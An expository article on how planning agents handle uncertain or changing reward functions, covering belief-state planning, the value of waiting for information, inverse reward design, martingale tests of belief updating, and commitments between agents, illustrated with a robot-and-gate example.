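# Agents that change their minds about reward: planning when goals are uncertain or shift

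## What it means to change one's mind about a reward

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions for their results, such as a person, a delivery robot, or a program that books flights. Many agents plan by choosing a whole course of action in advance, based on what they expect it to be worth. Goal revision means switching from one measure of worth to another partway through the plan. An agent may discover that its goal costs more than it expected, its tastes may change, or the person it works for may ask for something else. In each case, the agent is left with the rest of a plan that it would not choose now.

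Psychologists and economists have long studied such reversals in people, mostly as procrastination and temptation. Computer scientists encountered the problem in machines that act over many steps on someone's behalf. What the agent should do depends on why the measure changed and on what the agent has already done. It may have used resources it cannot recover, or made a promise that someone else's plans depend on.

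### A robot and a gate

*Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) uses a small example that will help explain nearly everything that follows. A robot and a person move on separate grids. The person wants to get past a gate and can either wait for it to open or take a longer, less desirable detour. Only the robot can open the gate, using a switch on its own grid, where a crowd may be gathering. In the simplest version, the robot has four steps. It enters a first cell, moves on to a fork, and from there goes either to the switch, which always works, or to a refuge out of the crowd's way. It spends its last two steps at whichever place it chose.

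The standard model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define it by four components: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores each step. Here the state is the robot's cell together with the position of the gate, and the actions are moves. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation that can arise. The horizon is the number of steps, $H$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward from its starting state $s_1$:

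$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_1,a_1)+r(s_2,a_2)+\dots+r(s_H,a_H)\,\big]$$

where $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the state and the action at step $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that chance may bring while the agent follows $\pi$. To say that a robot "wants" something means no more than that its reward function scores the thing highly.

The robot does not know whether there will be a crowd. It gives each case a probability of one half, and the rewards differ between them:

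| | No crowd | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| First cell | −1 | −1.01 |
| Fork | 0.01 | 0 |
| Switch, each step | 1 | −2 |
| Refuge, each step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total if the robot opens the gate | 1.01 | −5.01 |
| Total if it goes to the refuge | −0.79 | −0.81 |

Averaged over the two cases, the robot's reward is −2 for opening the gate and −0.8 for the refuge. (Durfee and Singh print −3 for the gate, but their totals average −2, and both figures rank the options the same way.) The open gate is worth 3 to the person. If the robot adds her gain to its own reward, the gate totals 1 and the refuge −0.8, so the robot sets out for the switch.

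Then the robot enters the first cell and receives −1.01 instead of −1. The difference is tiny, but it reveals the crowd. Opening the gate is now worth −5.01 + 3 = −2.01 and going to the refuge −0.81, so after one step of a sensible plan, the robot prefers to abandon it.

The robot's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible reward function. Before the first step, each probability is one half. Bayes' rule then reweights each function by how well it predicted the observation, which leaves one function with probability one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the general method, in which an agent that cannot see everything relevant keeps an internal summary, updates it with every observation, and uses it to choose actions. In the gate problem only the reward is hidden, so the summary needs just the physical state and the belief, which together form the belief state.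 At the fork, the robot is in the same cell with or without a crowd, but its belief state differs, so a policy defined on belief states can send it to the switch in one case and to the refuge in the other.

### Four causes of goal revision

The robot changes its mind by learning about a reward that was fixed all along, even when a gathering crowd seems to change the reward itself. In Durfee and Singh's fuller version, the cost has a 10 per cent chance of going up at every step. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty* (Zhang, Durfee and colleagues, 2016), a later paper with the same title, treats the true reward function as one draw from a known list, made once and never altered. It also counts the same cell at two different steps as two different states, so one function on the list can include a crowd that arrives at step three. The robot doesn't know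 at first which function on the list is the true one, but finds out later.

In a preference change, the standard itself changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Suppose Alice has learned nothing new about her health or the food, and simply no longer cares as she did. Then no single fixed reward function makes both requests reasonable.

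It is not always clear what counts as a change in reward. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to say a person's reward has changed when only their beliefs about the world have, and debatable to say so when someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another. But the methods that infer a person's reward function from choices or ratings do not reliably separate preferences from beliefs, moods and appetites. An agent that relies on such a method may infer a new reward function when the person has only learned something from the news.

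A single reward function can account for Alice's changing preferences if her current preferences are included in the state and the function takes them as an input. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone must still decide whether to score each step by her preferences at that moment, the ones she began with, or the ones she ends up with, and these choices lead to different policies.

Some reversals are predictable from the way an agent weighs time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Offered 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 dollars in 31, this person values the first at 100/31, about 3.23, and the second at 110/32, about 3.44, and so prefers to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the values are 100 and 55,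 and the person takes the 100 dollars. Only the delays have changed, so anyone who knew the formula could have predicted the switch. Economists call this pattern time inconsistency.

Finally, the user may revise the task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) study this in language-model agents that carry out errands on websites. They distinguish additions (a new requirement), revisions (a correction to a mistaken request) and retractions (a requirement withdrawn). In their tasks, the first request and the later messages always add up to one intention that the user had from the start, so the agent is learning about a fixed goal. A user whose goal had changed could send the same messages, so the agent may not be able to tell the two cases apart from the messages alone.

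### Turning back half-way

An observer sees the robot head for the switch, reach the fork, and turn away towards the refuge. Any of four explanations would fit this same path on the grid. The robot may have found the crowd. Somebody may have replaced its reward function with one that gives no weight to the person at the gate. The robot may discount the future so steeply that a small penalty two steps away looked acceptable but the same penalty one step away does not. Or the person may have called to say that she took the detour.

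Evans and colleagues gave human judges a similar problem. In their drawings, a figure takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop near the end. Judges who knew nothing of the walker's history or knowledge tended to favour two explanations over temptation, that the walker didn't know about a nearer branch of the doughnut shop or that the walker liked this branch better. A separate group, 120 people across two versions of the task, had already seen the walker choose the café on earlier days and knew that the walker had the facts right. Those in this group who saw the detour into the doughnut shop rated giving in to temptation highest. The samples are small and the drawings simple, but the result is what one would expect. It matters for any machine that tries to infer goals from behaviour, because people interpreted the same path differently depending on what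 else they knew.

The cause of the change determines what the agent should do about it. A useful test is whether the agent would have approved of turning back if it had known at the outset everything it would learn later. The robot that finds a crowd would have approved, because it still applies the same standard and now has better information. If nobody else is involved, it should switch. It can also plan for a possible switch by favouring first steps that keep both routes open until it learns whether there is a crowd.

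Alice's earlier self might still object even if she were told everything. More information does not reconcile her earlier and current standards, so the switch needs some further justification, such as her current self's authority over her own life. The opposing argument is that her earlier self foresaw the change and asked for help resisting it.

In the 100-dollar example, the earlier self objects too, but here it can predict the reversal and act first. Evans and colleagues describe a walker who knows the doughnut shop will be tempting and takes a longer road to the café to avoid passing it. This only works if the walker chooses the longer road before the shop is in sight.

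A revised instruction calls for yet another response, because the agent's own reward was only a stand-in for what the person wanted. If she has taken the detour, opening the gate doesn't help her and the robot should stop. Obeying the latest message is a good rule when the message corrects a mistake, but it is doubtful for Alice's assistant, which Alice told in advance to refuse exactly this request. She might have changed her mind after careful thought, or this might be the lapse she was guarding against, and the assistant can't tell which from her message.

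### Why a plan is harder to revise than a choice

A diner who changes their mind before ordering can still order anything on the menu. An agent that changes its mind partway through a plan has already altered its situation, so it can choose only from the options its earlier steps have left.

When the robot changes its mind, the penalty it has already received matters less than the options it has lost. The −1.01 for the first cell appears in both of its totals, so it doesn't affect the choice at the fork. In the original layout, the robot could change its mind without loss only because both plans happened to begin with the same step. Durfee and Singh describe a variant in which a wall separates the first cell from the fork and the first cell's reward is −0.99. The robot enters that cell based on the average of the possible rewards. It then learns the true reward function and sees that it should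 have started in the other direction, but by then it is too late to switch.

On a real website, the effects of the old plan also remain after the goal changes. Zou and colleagues chose to study web tasks because clicks and typed entries produce lasting changes. If an agent has filled in half of an order form when it receives new instructions, it has to work out which of its earlier actions still serve the new goal and which it must undo.

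A robot's change of mind can also harm people who relied on it. The person at the gate chooses between waiting and the detour according to what the robot has told her. If she waits because of its promise and it turns away at the fork, she loses too, and an account of the robot's rewards alone will miss her loss. *Handling Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Commitments* (Xuan and Lesser, 1999) gives figures for this kind of reliance. In one example, an agent that can count on another's result by a certain time expects to produce work of average quality 6.15, compared with 2.10 from its best alternative without that result. It also matters how early the agent learns that the promise will be broken. Both agents in the example have a deadline of 160 time units, and the one that makes the promise may find at time 60 that a different plan suits it better. If it says so immediately, the other has 100 units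 to rearrange its work, rather than the 40 it would have if it discovered the gap itself at time 120.

### Why promises fail

In work on commitments, the provider is the agent that makes a promise and the recipient is the agent that relies on it. Xuan and Lesser list three sources of doubt about whether a commitment will hold.

The provider may try to keep its promise and fail through bad luck. In their example, the promised task and an earlier task it depends on each fail one time in five, so the recipient has a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of getting anything useful. The provider may also revoke a promise it could have kept, because its beliefs and desires have changed. Finally, the provider knows only in part how much the promise matters to the recipient, so it may put great effort into something of little use, or cancel something vital for a small gain. Zhang and colleagues restate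 this last source of uncertainty more broadly, as a change in the provider's beliefs about the context, including whether the recipient is still relying on the promise.

Xuan and Lesser give a mild example of changed desires. Their provider re-plans when an early task turns out badly and another schedule looks more promising, but its measure of quality stays the same. Zhang and colleagues consider a provider that learns something about the reward itself. They mention a seller who must commit to one buyer while more lucrative orders may still arrive. If one does, the first buyer is still waiting and the seller can still deliver as agreed.

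Changed desires differ from bad luck because they leave the robot able to act as it had planned. A broken switch can prevent the robot from achieving the promised result. News about rewards, as Durfee and Singh point out, doesn't affect which states the robot can reach or with what probability. A provider that learns only about its rewards can always keep following its original policy, so if it drops the promise, it does so by choice.

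## Planning while learning what is rewarding

A robot that has made no promises is free to act on whatever it learns about its reward, but planning for that learning in advance is hard. The usual method treats the unknown reward function as a part of the world's state that never changes and that the robot can't see. Durfee and Singh classify the resulting problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the agent sees only part of the state. The possible reward functions are $R_1,\dots,R_n$, and the robot's belief $b$ assigns probability $b_i$ to $R_i$.

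### When the average reward is enough

If the robot will learn nothing about its reward until the plan is over, perhaps because it has no sensor for it, it can average the possible reward functions, weighted by its belief in each, and plan as if this mean reward were the true one. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for machines that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour and must act while still uncertain about it.

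The proof rests on the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards. Fix a policy $\pi$, and let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the number of times the robot can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. These counts depend on the policy and on how the world works, and the rewards play no part in them. If $R_i$ is the true function, the policy is worth the sum of $d_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)$ over all states and actions. Averaging over the list gives

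$$\sum_i b_i \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\Big[\sum_i b_i R_i(s,a)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right is the mean reward. Every policy therefore has the same expected value in the uncertain problem as in the problem with the mean reward, so the same policy is optimal in both.

That policy may be a compromise that isn't the best under any of the candidate reward functions. Suppose one function gives 10 for X, 0 for Y and 6 for Z, and an equally likely one gives 0 for X, 10 for Y and 6 for Z. Z is never the best option, but its mean reward of 6 beats the mean of 5 for X and Y. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a similar objection from Choi and Kim, that optimising the mean reward can produce behaviour inconsistent with the expert's. They are right if the aim is to explain what the expert did, but an agent that has to act now, without further information,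 should still choose Z.

The result also helps explain why the simple learning method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) can work. The method trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can predict rewards from new behaviour. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the mean reward given the observed behaviour, which is what a planner needs if it will learn nothing more about the reward. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, their method yields the best policy possible given that behaviour.

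The proof fails when the robot learns about the reward as it acts. If the robot turns away from the switch when it finds a crowd, the cells it visits depend on which reward function is true, so its visit counts can no longer be factored out of the average. In the gate example, the best plan for the mean reward was to open the gate regardless, for an expected total of 1 including the person's gain. A robot that opens the gate only when there is no crowd gets 4.01 half the time and −0.81 the other half, an average of 1.6, assuming that the person loses nothing by waiting in vain. No policy that ignores the first cell's reward can do as well.

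### Planning over beliefs

To plan for what it may learn, the robot works with belief states. Let $W_k(s,b)$ be the most it can expect to earn from step $k$ onwards, starting in state $s$ with belief $b$. Then

$$W_k(s,b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_i b_i R_i(s,a)+\sum_{s',o}P(s',o\mid s,a,b)\,W_{k+1}(s',b')\Big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $o$ is whatever the robot observes about its reward, and $b'$ is its belief after it applies Bayes' rule to that observation:

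$$b'_i=\frac{b_i\,P(o\mid R_i,s,a)}{\sum_j b_j\,P(o\mid R_j,s,a)}$$

The robot sets the value after the last step to zero, since no reward remains, and works backwards. The first term in the square brackets is the mean reward of the next action. The second is the value of everything that may follow, which depends on where the robot will be and what it will know. An action can therefore be worth taking purely for its effect on $b'$. If no observation is informative, $b'$ always equals $b$, and the equation reduces to ordinary planning with the mean reward.

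This model is a Markov decision process with belief states in place of states, so any standard method can solve it in principle, but its size makes this difficult. A robot on nine cells with a gate that is open or shut has 18 states, so with a known reward function a ten-step plan needs 180 entries. If the robot has four moves and can make two possible reward observations after each, ten steps allow $8^{10}$ sequences of moves and observations, more than a billion, even if the moves have no random effects. Some of these sequences lead to the same belief state and can share an entry. In the simplest gate problem, the first observation removes all uncertainty, so only three beliefs can occur. Many more are possible when observations are noisy and there are more candidate reward functions. As Durfee and Singh note, exact methods work only on small problems, though approximate methods can handle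 larger ones.

An alternative that takes less computation is to plan for the current mean reward, take one step, update the belief and plan again with the new mean. Durfee and Singh call this the iterative mean-reward approach. At the gate it does as well as the full calculation, because the robot learns about the crowd on a step it would have taken anyway. But the method plans each step as if the robot will learn nothing more, so it gives no extra value to actions that reveal information or keep a second route open. This is why it goes wrong in the layout with the wall, where the robot gets the information only after choosing a route.

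### What waiting is worth

A smaller problem shows how much reward an agent can lose through that blindness. The agent must choose irreversibly between A, which gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and B, which gives 6. It can also wait, which reduces its reward by $c$, and learn A's reward before choosing.

A planner that uses the mean reward values A at 5 and B at 6. Waiting looks like paying $c$ to face the same choice again, so it takes B for 6. If it did wait, it would take A in the half of cases where A pays 10 and B in the other half:

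$$\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(6)-c=8-c$$

Waiting is better whenever $c$ is below 2. Replanning after each observation doesn't help, because the planner takes B before it has observed anything.

The advantage of 2 depends on how evenly matched the options were. If A yields 10 with probability $p$, finding out is worth $4p$ when $p$ is at most 0.6, and $6(1-p)$ above that. The value peaks at 2.4 when $p$ is 0.6, where A and B have equal means, and falls to zero when the agent is already sure about A. The value also depends on how accurate the information is. If $p$ is one half and waiting brings only a report on A that is right with probability $q$, then A is worth $10q$ after a favourable report. The report is therefore worthless unless $q$ is above 0.6, because the agent would take B either way. At $q=0.8$ the report is worth 1.

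In *Strategic Attribute Learning*, Benkert, Matysková and Starkov (2025) study how someone with a limited number of tests should divide them among several unknowns. If the same person runs the tests and makes the decision, they should use the most tests on unknowns that are both important and uncertain. In their model, the person chooses an amount and can adjust it smoothly, so even a little information improves the decision. When someone must choose between two irreversible options, information is useful only if it changes which option ranks higher.

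Free information can't lower a lone agent's expected reward, because the agent can ignore it. This assumes that the agent who learns also makes the choice, and by the same standard. In Benkert and colleagues' main model, a researcher runs the tests and a decision-maker with different priorities chooses. If the researcher expects the decision-maker to react too strongly to any news, the researcher may do best to run no tests. An agent whose preferences will change before it acts could be in the researcher's position, with its later self as the decision-maker.

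Economists arrived at the value of waiting by studying land conservation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness whose future benefits are unknown. Development can be postponed but not undone, so the prospect of learning more adds a premium to preservation, even for someone who isn't averse to risk. Henry independently reached the same conclusion in 1974. The OECD defines this premium, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The premium exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The agent in the example would have no reason to wait if it could take B, discover A's value while enjoying B, and then exchange one for the other without losing anything.

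The premium isn't quite the same as the value of information in the whole problem. Learning raises the value of waiting from $6-c$ to $8-c$, a difference of 2, but the agent gains only $2-c$, because without the chance to learn it would have taken B at once. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, proved that the two quantities are distinct though one bounds the other, and that some of these conclusions need changing when development can be partial. The general rule that the prospect of learning favours flexibility also has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

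In 1979, Kreps studied choices between menus, where a person picks a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who always likes having extra items, and meets one further consistency condition, behaves as if they valued each menu by adding up the value of its best item under each of several possible future tastes. In the example, the menu with only A is worth 5, the one with only B is worth 6, and the one with both is worth 8. But this preference for flexibility doesn't show what the person is unsure about. They might expect to learn facts about A, or they might expect their tastes to change and be content to satisfy whichever tastes they end up with.

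In their work on adaptive utility in the 1970s, Cyert and DeGroot modeled a consumer who has a fixed utility function with unknown parameters and learns about it by consuming things. Ordering an unfamiliar dish provides a meal and information that helps with choosing future meals. This is again planning over beliefs, with the consumer's own tastes as the hidden part of the state. In this model, many apparent changes of taste are cases of the consumer discovering tastes they already had.

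### A plan that already contains its revisions

The solution to a belief-state problem is a complete contingent plan, which gives an action for every situation and belief the agent might reach. For the agent choosing between A and B, when $c$ is below 2, the plan is to wait, then take A if its reward is 10 and B otherwise. An agent that waits and then takes B is following this plan, though it may look as if it has given up on A.

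Such an agent never gains by leaving its plan. Suppose that it could, and that in some belief state it might actually reach, a different continuation had a higher expected value. It could then have written that continuation into the original plan for that belief state and left everything else alone. The original plan would have been worth more, which contradicts the assumption that it was the best available. Durfee and Singh use this property to explain why a robot with a complete plan never benefits from deviating, even when the plan also has to satisfy a promise. (How a robot with a less complete plan can revise it and still keep a promise is a harder matter, which comes later.)

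The argument holds only if the agent judges the continuation by the same standard as before, updates by Bayes' rule, and has foreseen every observation and option that can arise. When one of these conditions fails, the agent can find a better continuation that the plan doesn't include. The robot that set out for the switch based on the mean reward had a reason to turn back because its plan didn't account for what it would learn at the first cell. Real agents' plans are often incomplete in the same way because a complete plan takes so much computation.

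### Telling learning from other changes

A Bayesian agent can't expect its belief to move in any particular direction on average. Weight each possible new belief by the chance of the observation that would produce it, and the result is the present belief:

$$\sum_o P(o)\,b'_i(o)=\sum_o b_i\,P(o\mid R_i)=b_i$$

Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The agent's estimate of the reward from a fixed option is also a martingale. The estimate for A is 5 before the wait and either 10 or 0 afterwards, which still averages 5. The estimate for opening the gate behaves the same way when the robot enters the first cell.

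People can sometimes predict the direction of their own next change of mind, though this rule is sometimes stated as if they never could. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that A's reward is 10, and is about to find out, will probably become more confident. The expected change is still zero, because a 90 per cent chance of rising by 0.1 balances a 10 per cent chance of falling by 0.9. This zero expected change holds only for beliefs and for estimates of the value of a fixed course of action. The value of the better of A and B goes from 6 to an average of 8 when the agent finds out A's reward, because it can then use that knowledge to choose between them.

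This gives a test for separating learning from other changes of mind. If an agent can foresee that its estimate will on average be lower tomorrow, then either it should lower the estimate today or the coming change isn't learning. The person who prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 fails the test, because that preference can reverse without any new information. Planning around foreseeable reversals needs its own methods. The equation also holds whatever the agent does, so the agent can choose an action that will teach it more, but not one that makes a favoured reward function more probable on average. If an agent can do the latter, its actions are influencing the goal or corrupting the evidence.

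Predictability has to be judged by what the agent itself knows, because a teacher who has the answer can easily predict which way a pupil's beliefs will move. Failing the test doesn't show the cause, since biased reasoning and a change of preference can both produce a predictable drift.

Passing this test doesn't prove that an agent is learning, either. Suppose a drinker starts with one mark for tea and one for coffee, picks each drink with probability equal to its share of the marks, and then adds a mark for the drink picked. The expected share of tea tomorrow always equals its share today, so the preference passes the test, but the drinker is forming a habit and has no hidden fact about tea to discover. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) describes artificial agents that acquire preferences in a related way, by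 counting the states or outcomes they have met. The agents settled into a small area when the grid stayed the same and went on exploring when its layout kept changing. They had no reward function to find, so a planner would be wrong to treat their preferences as evidence about one.

Researchers have also applied the test to language models, whose beliefs must be inferred from text or predictions. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found that models violated the martingale property in controlled experiments with synthetic data. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used more natural questions. Models from 2024 and 2025 reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers, while a separate model rated how strongly the text favoured an answer at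 each stage. The researchers then fitted a line relating each change in belief to the belief before it, and for a Bayesian the slope of that line should be zero.

When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The slope averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.103, a model that starts half a unit higher on the zero-to-one scale moves up by about 0.05 more per step. The models received no outside evidence as they reasoned, so the result doesn't show how they respond to new evidence. The belief ratings are imperfect, but independent errors in rating the earlier belief would lower the slope, so they can't explain the positive values.

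*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test, with a correction for such errors, to agents that choose experiments, and adds a check on how much their beliefs move. For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty in a belief $b$ is $b(1-b)$, and the expected sum of squared changes should equal the expected fall in uncertainty. A single change from 0.5 to certainty, for example, has a square of 0.25 and removes 0.25 of uncertainty. If a belief swings back and forth and ends where it began, the squared changes add up but the uncertainty has not fallen. An agent whose beliefs regularly do this is overreacting to its evidence, even if the swings cancel out and it passes the first test.

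### When the stated reward is only evidence

So far the list of reward functions has been given. It often comes from a person, and people leave things out when they write down what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as an observation about the intended one. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and tests a reward function on a map of grass and dirt. The robot is then used somewhere with lava. The stated function may give lava any value, because that value made no difference on the test map.

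The inference assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well where they test them. If $r^*$ is the intended function and $\tilde r$ the stated one,

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,V^*(\tilde r)\big)$$

where $V^*(\tilde r)$ is the amount of intended reward that a robot following $\tilde r$ would earn on the test map, and $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about $r^*$. Functions that disagree only about lava would lead to the same behaviour on a map without any, so the evidence can't separate them and the robot remains unsure about lava. It becomes fairly sure about grass, which the designer did test. The calculation is expensive because it compares $\tilde r$ with everything else the designer could have written, and each alternative is a planning problem of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used approximations.

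The mean-reward result implies that a robot maximising expected reward will drive straight through lava if it believes lava is as likely to be good as bad, since the mean value is then zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw that planning this way would discard the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. Their robot instead samples reward functions from its belief and chooses the path that does best under the least favourable of them. In their simulations, it reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor for each type of terrain. It also avoided lava when it had only raw readings and the designer had forgotten that lava existed. It did worse when a classifier had already sorted each cell into one of the familiar types, since some of the lava then looked like the target.

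Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a large pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would work better. Suppose a path across the lava gives 1 more reward than a detour, not counting the lava itself, which is worth 10 or −10 with equal chance. A robot that plans with the mean crosses, for an expected gain of 1 over the detour, while a cautious one takes the detour and gains 0. If the robot can ask first, and asking reduces its reward by $c$, its expected gain is $5.5-c$, so it should ask whenever $c$ is below 4.5. Asking has the same role here as waiting had in the choice between A and B.

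*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments and treats all of them as evidence about one intended function. This made the designers' work easier and improved the results. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with further rounds of queries. Treating a stated goal as evidence about the intended one now extends beyond robots with hand-written rewards. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as an incomplete version of what the user intends, missing the requirements they took for granted and the alternatives they had already rejected. When the user later mentions one of these, the agent learns more about the original goal, though the message may look like a new goal.

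### A reward that is not on the list

All of this assumes that the true reward function is on the agent's list, or close to one that is. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, so a function with a prior of zero stays at zero however much evidence supports it. If the robot at the gate knows only about crowds, but the cell by the switch has flooded, it may explain what it finds as a crowd and become certain of it. It may also observe a reward that no function on its list allows, in which case the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the new belief is undefined.

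Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this limit. Their method works with weighted sums of features, and if the features were the colours of the terrain, probably no weighting would come close to what the designer wants. Choosing for the worst case doesn't help, because it protects the robot only against the reward functions it considers. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a robot whose model of a person's preferences omits something they care about can go on choosing badly forever, however long it watches them. Under fairly general conditions, strong optimisation of any fixed, incomplete measure leads to unlimited losses, because the robot keeps taking shared resources from whatever the measure leaves out.

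Errors about how people behave can do similar harm. Schwarzer and colleagues review proofs that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both what people want and how they pursue it, and that in some settings a tiny error about how they pursue it produces an enormous error about what they want. Their method doesn't assume a model of behaviour, but it needs examples with known rewards, and the people it later observes must behave like those in the examples.

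An incomplete list also weakens the two guarantees. A complete contingent plan has no entry for a reward the agent never considered, so leaving the plan may now be an improvement. The agent still expects its beliefs to move in no particular direction, but someone who knows what is missing could predict where they will go. A longer list reduces the danger, but it makes the planning problem larger and gives a cautious planner more possibilities to guard against. Hadfield-Menell proposes letting the person keep revising the measure, or limiting how much the robot changes in the world. An agent can also reserve some probability for "none of these", and stop or ask when every function on its list predicts badly. It can't plan beyond that point in the same detail, because it can't score the later steps with a reward function it hasn't thought of.

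## What a promise requires when the agent may stop wanting to keep it

Suppose the robot has told the person at the gate to wait, then finds the crowd and would rather go to the refuge. What it promised determines whether it may turn away. Researchers have treated promises between agents as goals, contracts, forecasts, and limits on how an agent may act.

### Conditions for dropping a goal

The logical accounts, such as Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), list the conditions under which an agent may give up a goal. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes two kinds of commitment in Cohen and Levesque's theory. A fanatically committed agent keeps its goal until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it can't. An agent with a relativized commitment may also drop the goal when it believes that specified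 conditions hold. At the gate, a fanatically committed robot would push on through the crowd because it believes it can still reach the switch, while a robot whose commitment depended on a clear path would turn back.

These rules govern what an agent does with its own goals. Munindar Singh (2012), in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, argues that a promise to someone else is different because it is a public relationship between a debtor and a creditor, and it exists whatever either of them privately believes or wants. In his example, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, perhaps only to stop her from accepting another offer. Bianca is still committed, and Alessia can complain if Bianca doesn't honour the offer. On this view, the robot's change of mind doesn't affect what it owes. A creditor can release a debtor, but a debtor that cancels hasn't complied.

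Jennings (1993) and others applied dropping conditions to goals that several agents pursue together. As Durfee and Singh summarise, an agent may drop its part of a joint goal if it believes its part is impossible, the goal is no longer worth pursuing, or another agent has dropped out. By convention, it must then tell the agents that depend on it. The robot that finds the crowd could say that the goal is no longer worth pursuing. Durfee and Singh object that this condition would let an agent abandon its partners for a slightly better goal, and a promise that is so easy to drop is of little use for planning.

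Letting an agent stop trying when success is impossible seems safer, but it doesn't specify how careful the agent must be beforehand. If every route to the switch might fail, a rule against risking failure would forbid them all. Without such a rule, the robot could take a reckless route and then truthfully report that it can't reach the switch.

The parties can also write their own conditions into a promise, as a seller does by promising to deliver once the buyer has paid. This works when both sides can check the condition. But the parties can choose any condition, and one such as "unless something better comes up" makes the promise worthless.

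### Paying to withdraw

Sandholm and Lesser (2001) recognised that nobody can list everything that might affect a promise, or check most of it from a distance. Their solution was to attach a penalty to withdrawal, so that the provider may change its mind for any reason if it pays the penalty. *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes and criticises this solution.

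In the gate example, once the robot has found the crowd, it gets −5.01 by opening the gate and −0.81 by leaving, so it withdraws whenever the penalty is below 4.2. If the penalty is 3, which is what the open gate is worth to the person, the robot accepts the penalty and leaves. It saves 4.2 and she loses 3, so together they are better off. If the gate were worth 5 to her, a penalty of 5 would make the robot keep its promise. A penalty equal to the recipient's loss therefore makes even a selfish provider take that loss into account.

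Whoever sets the penalty has to know her loss. She also can't tell how likely the robot is to withdraw, because she can't see its possible reward functions or its chances of failing. If she were fully compensated, not knowing this wouldn't hurt her. But money wouldn't get her through the gate, and anyone waiting for her on the other side would receive nothing.

### A probability as a forecast

Xuan and Lesser had the provider attach probabilities to its promise so that the recipient could prepare for failure. Durfee and Singh also describe a simpler scheme from a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its agents updated their probabilities only as events unfolded, then exchanged the new figures and re-planned.

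A robot working this way may turn away from the crowd, as long as it reports that the probability of an open gate has fallen from 1 to 0. This report and the earlier one are both accurate, but the new one helps the person only if she still has time to take the detour. The earlier report did nothing to keep the robot on course, because the probability only described whatever policy the robot was following.

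### Promising to act in a certain way

Durfee, Singh and Zhang reverse the order. The parties first agree on a probability, and the provider must then choose a policy that meets it. A probabilistic commitment consists of a set of states $\Phi$ that the recipient wants, a time $T$ and a probability $\rho$. For a promise to open the gate by the fourth step, $\Phi$ contains every state in which the gate is open, and $T$ is 4. The provider must follow a policy $\pi$ for which

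$$\Pr\big(s_T\in\Phi\mid s_1,\,b,\,\pi\big)\ \ge\ \rho$$

where $s_1$ is the state in which it made the promise and $b$ is its belief at that moment. (The formula concerns the state at time $T$ itself, but a gate that stays open once opened is open at $T$ if the robot opened it at any time before.) The policy may respond to anything the provider observes later. Many policies may satisfy the inequality, and the provider is free to follow whichever gives it the highest expected reward. If none does, it shouldn't make the promise.

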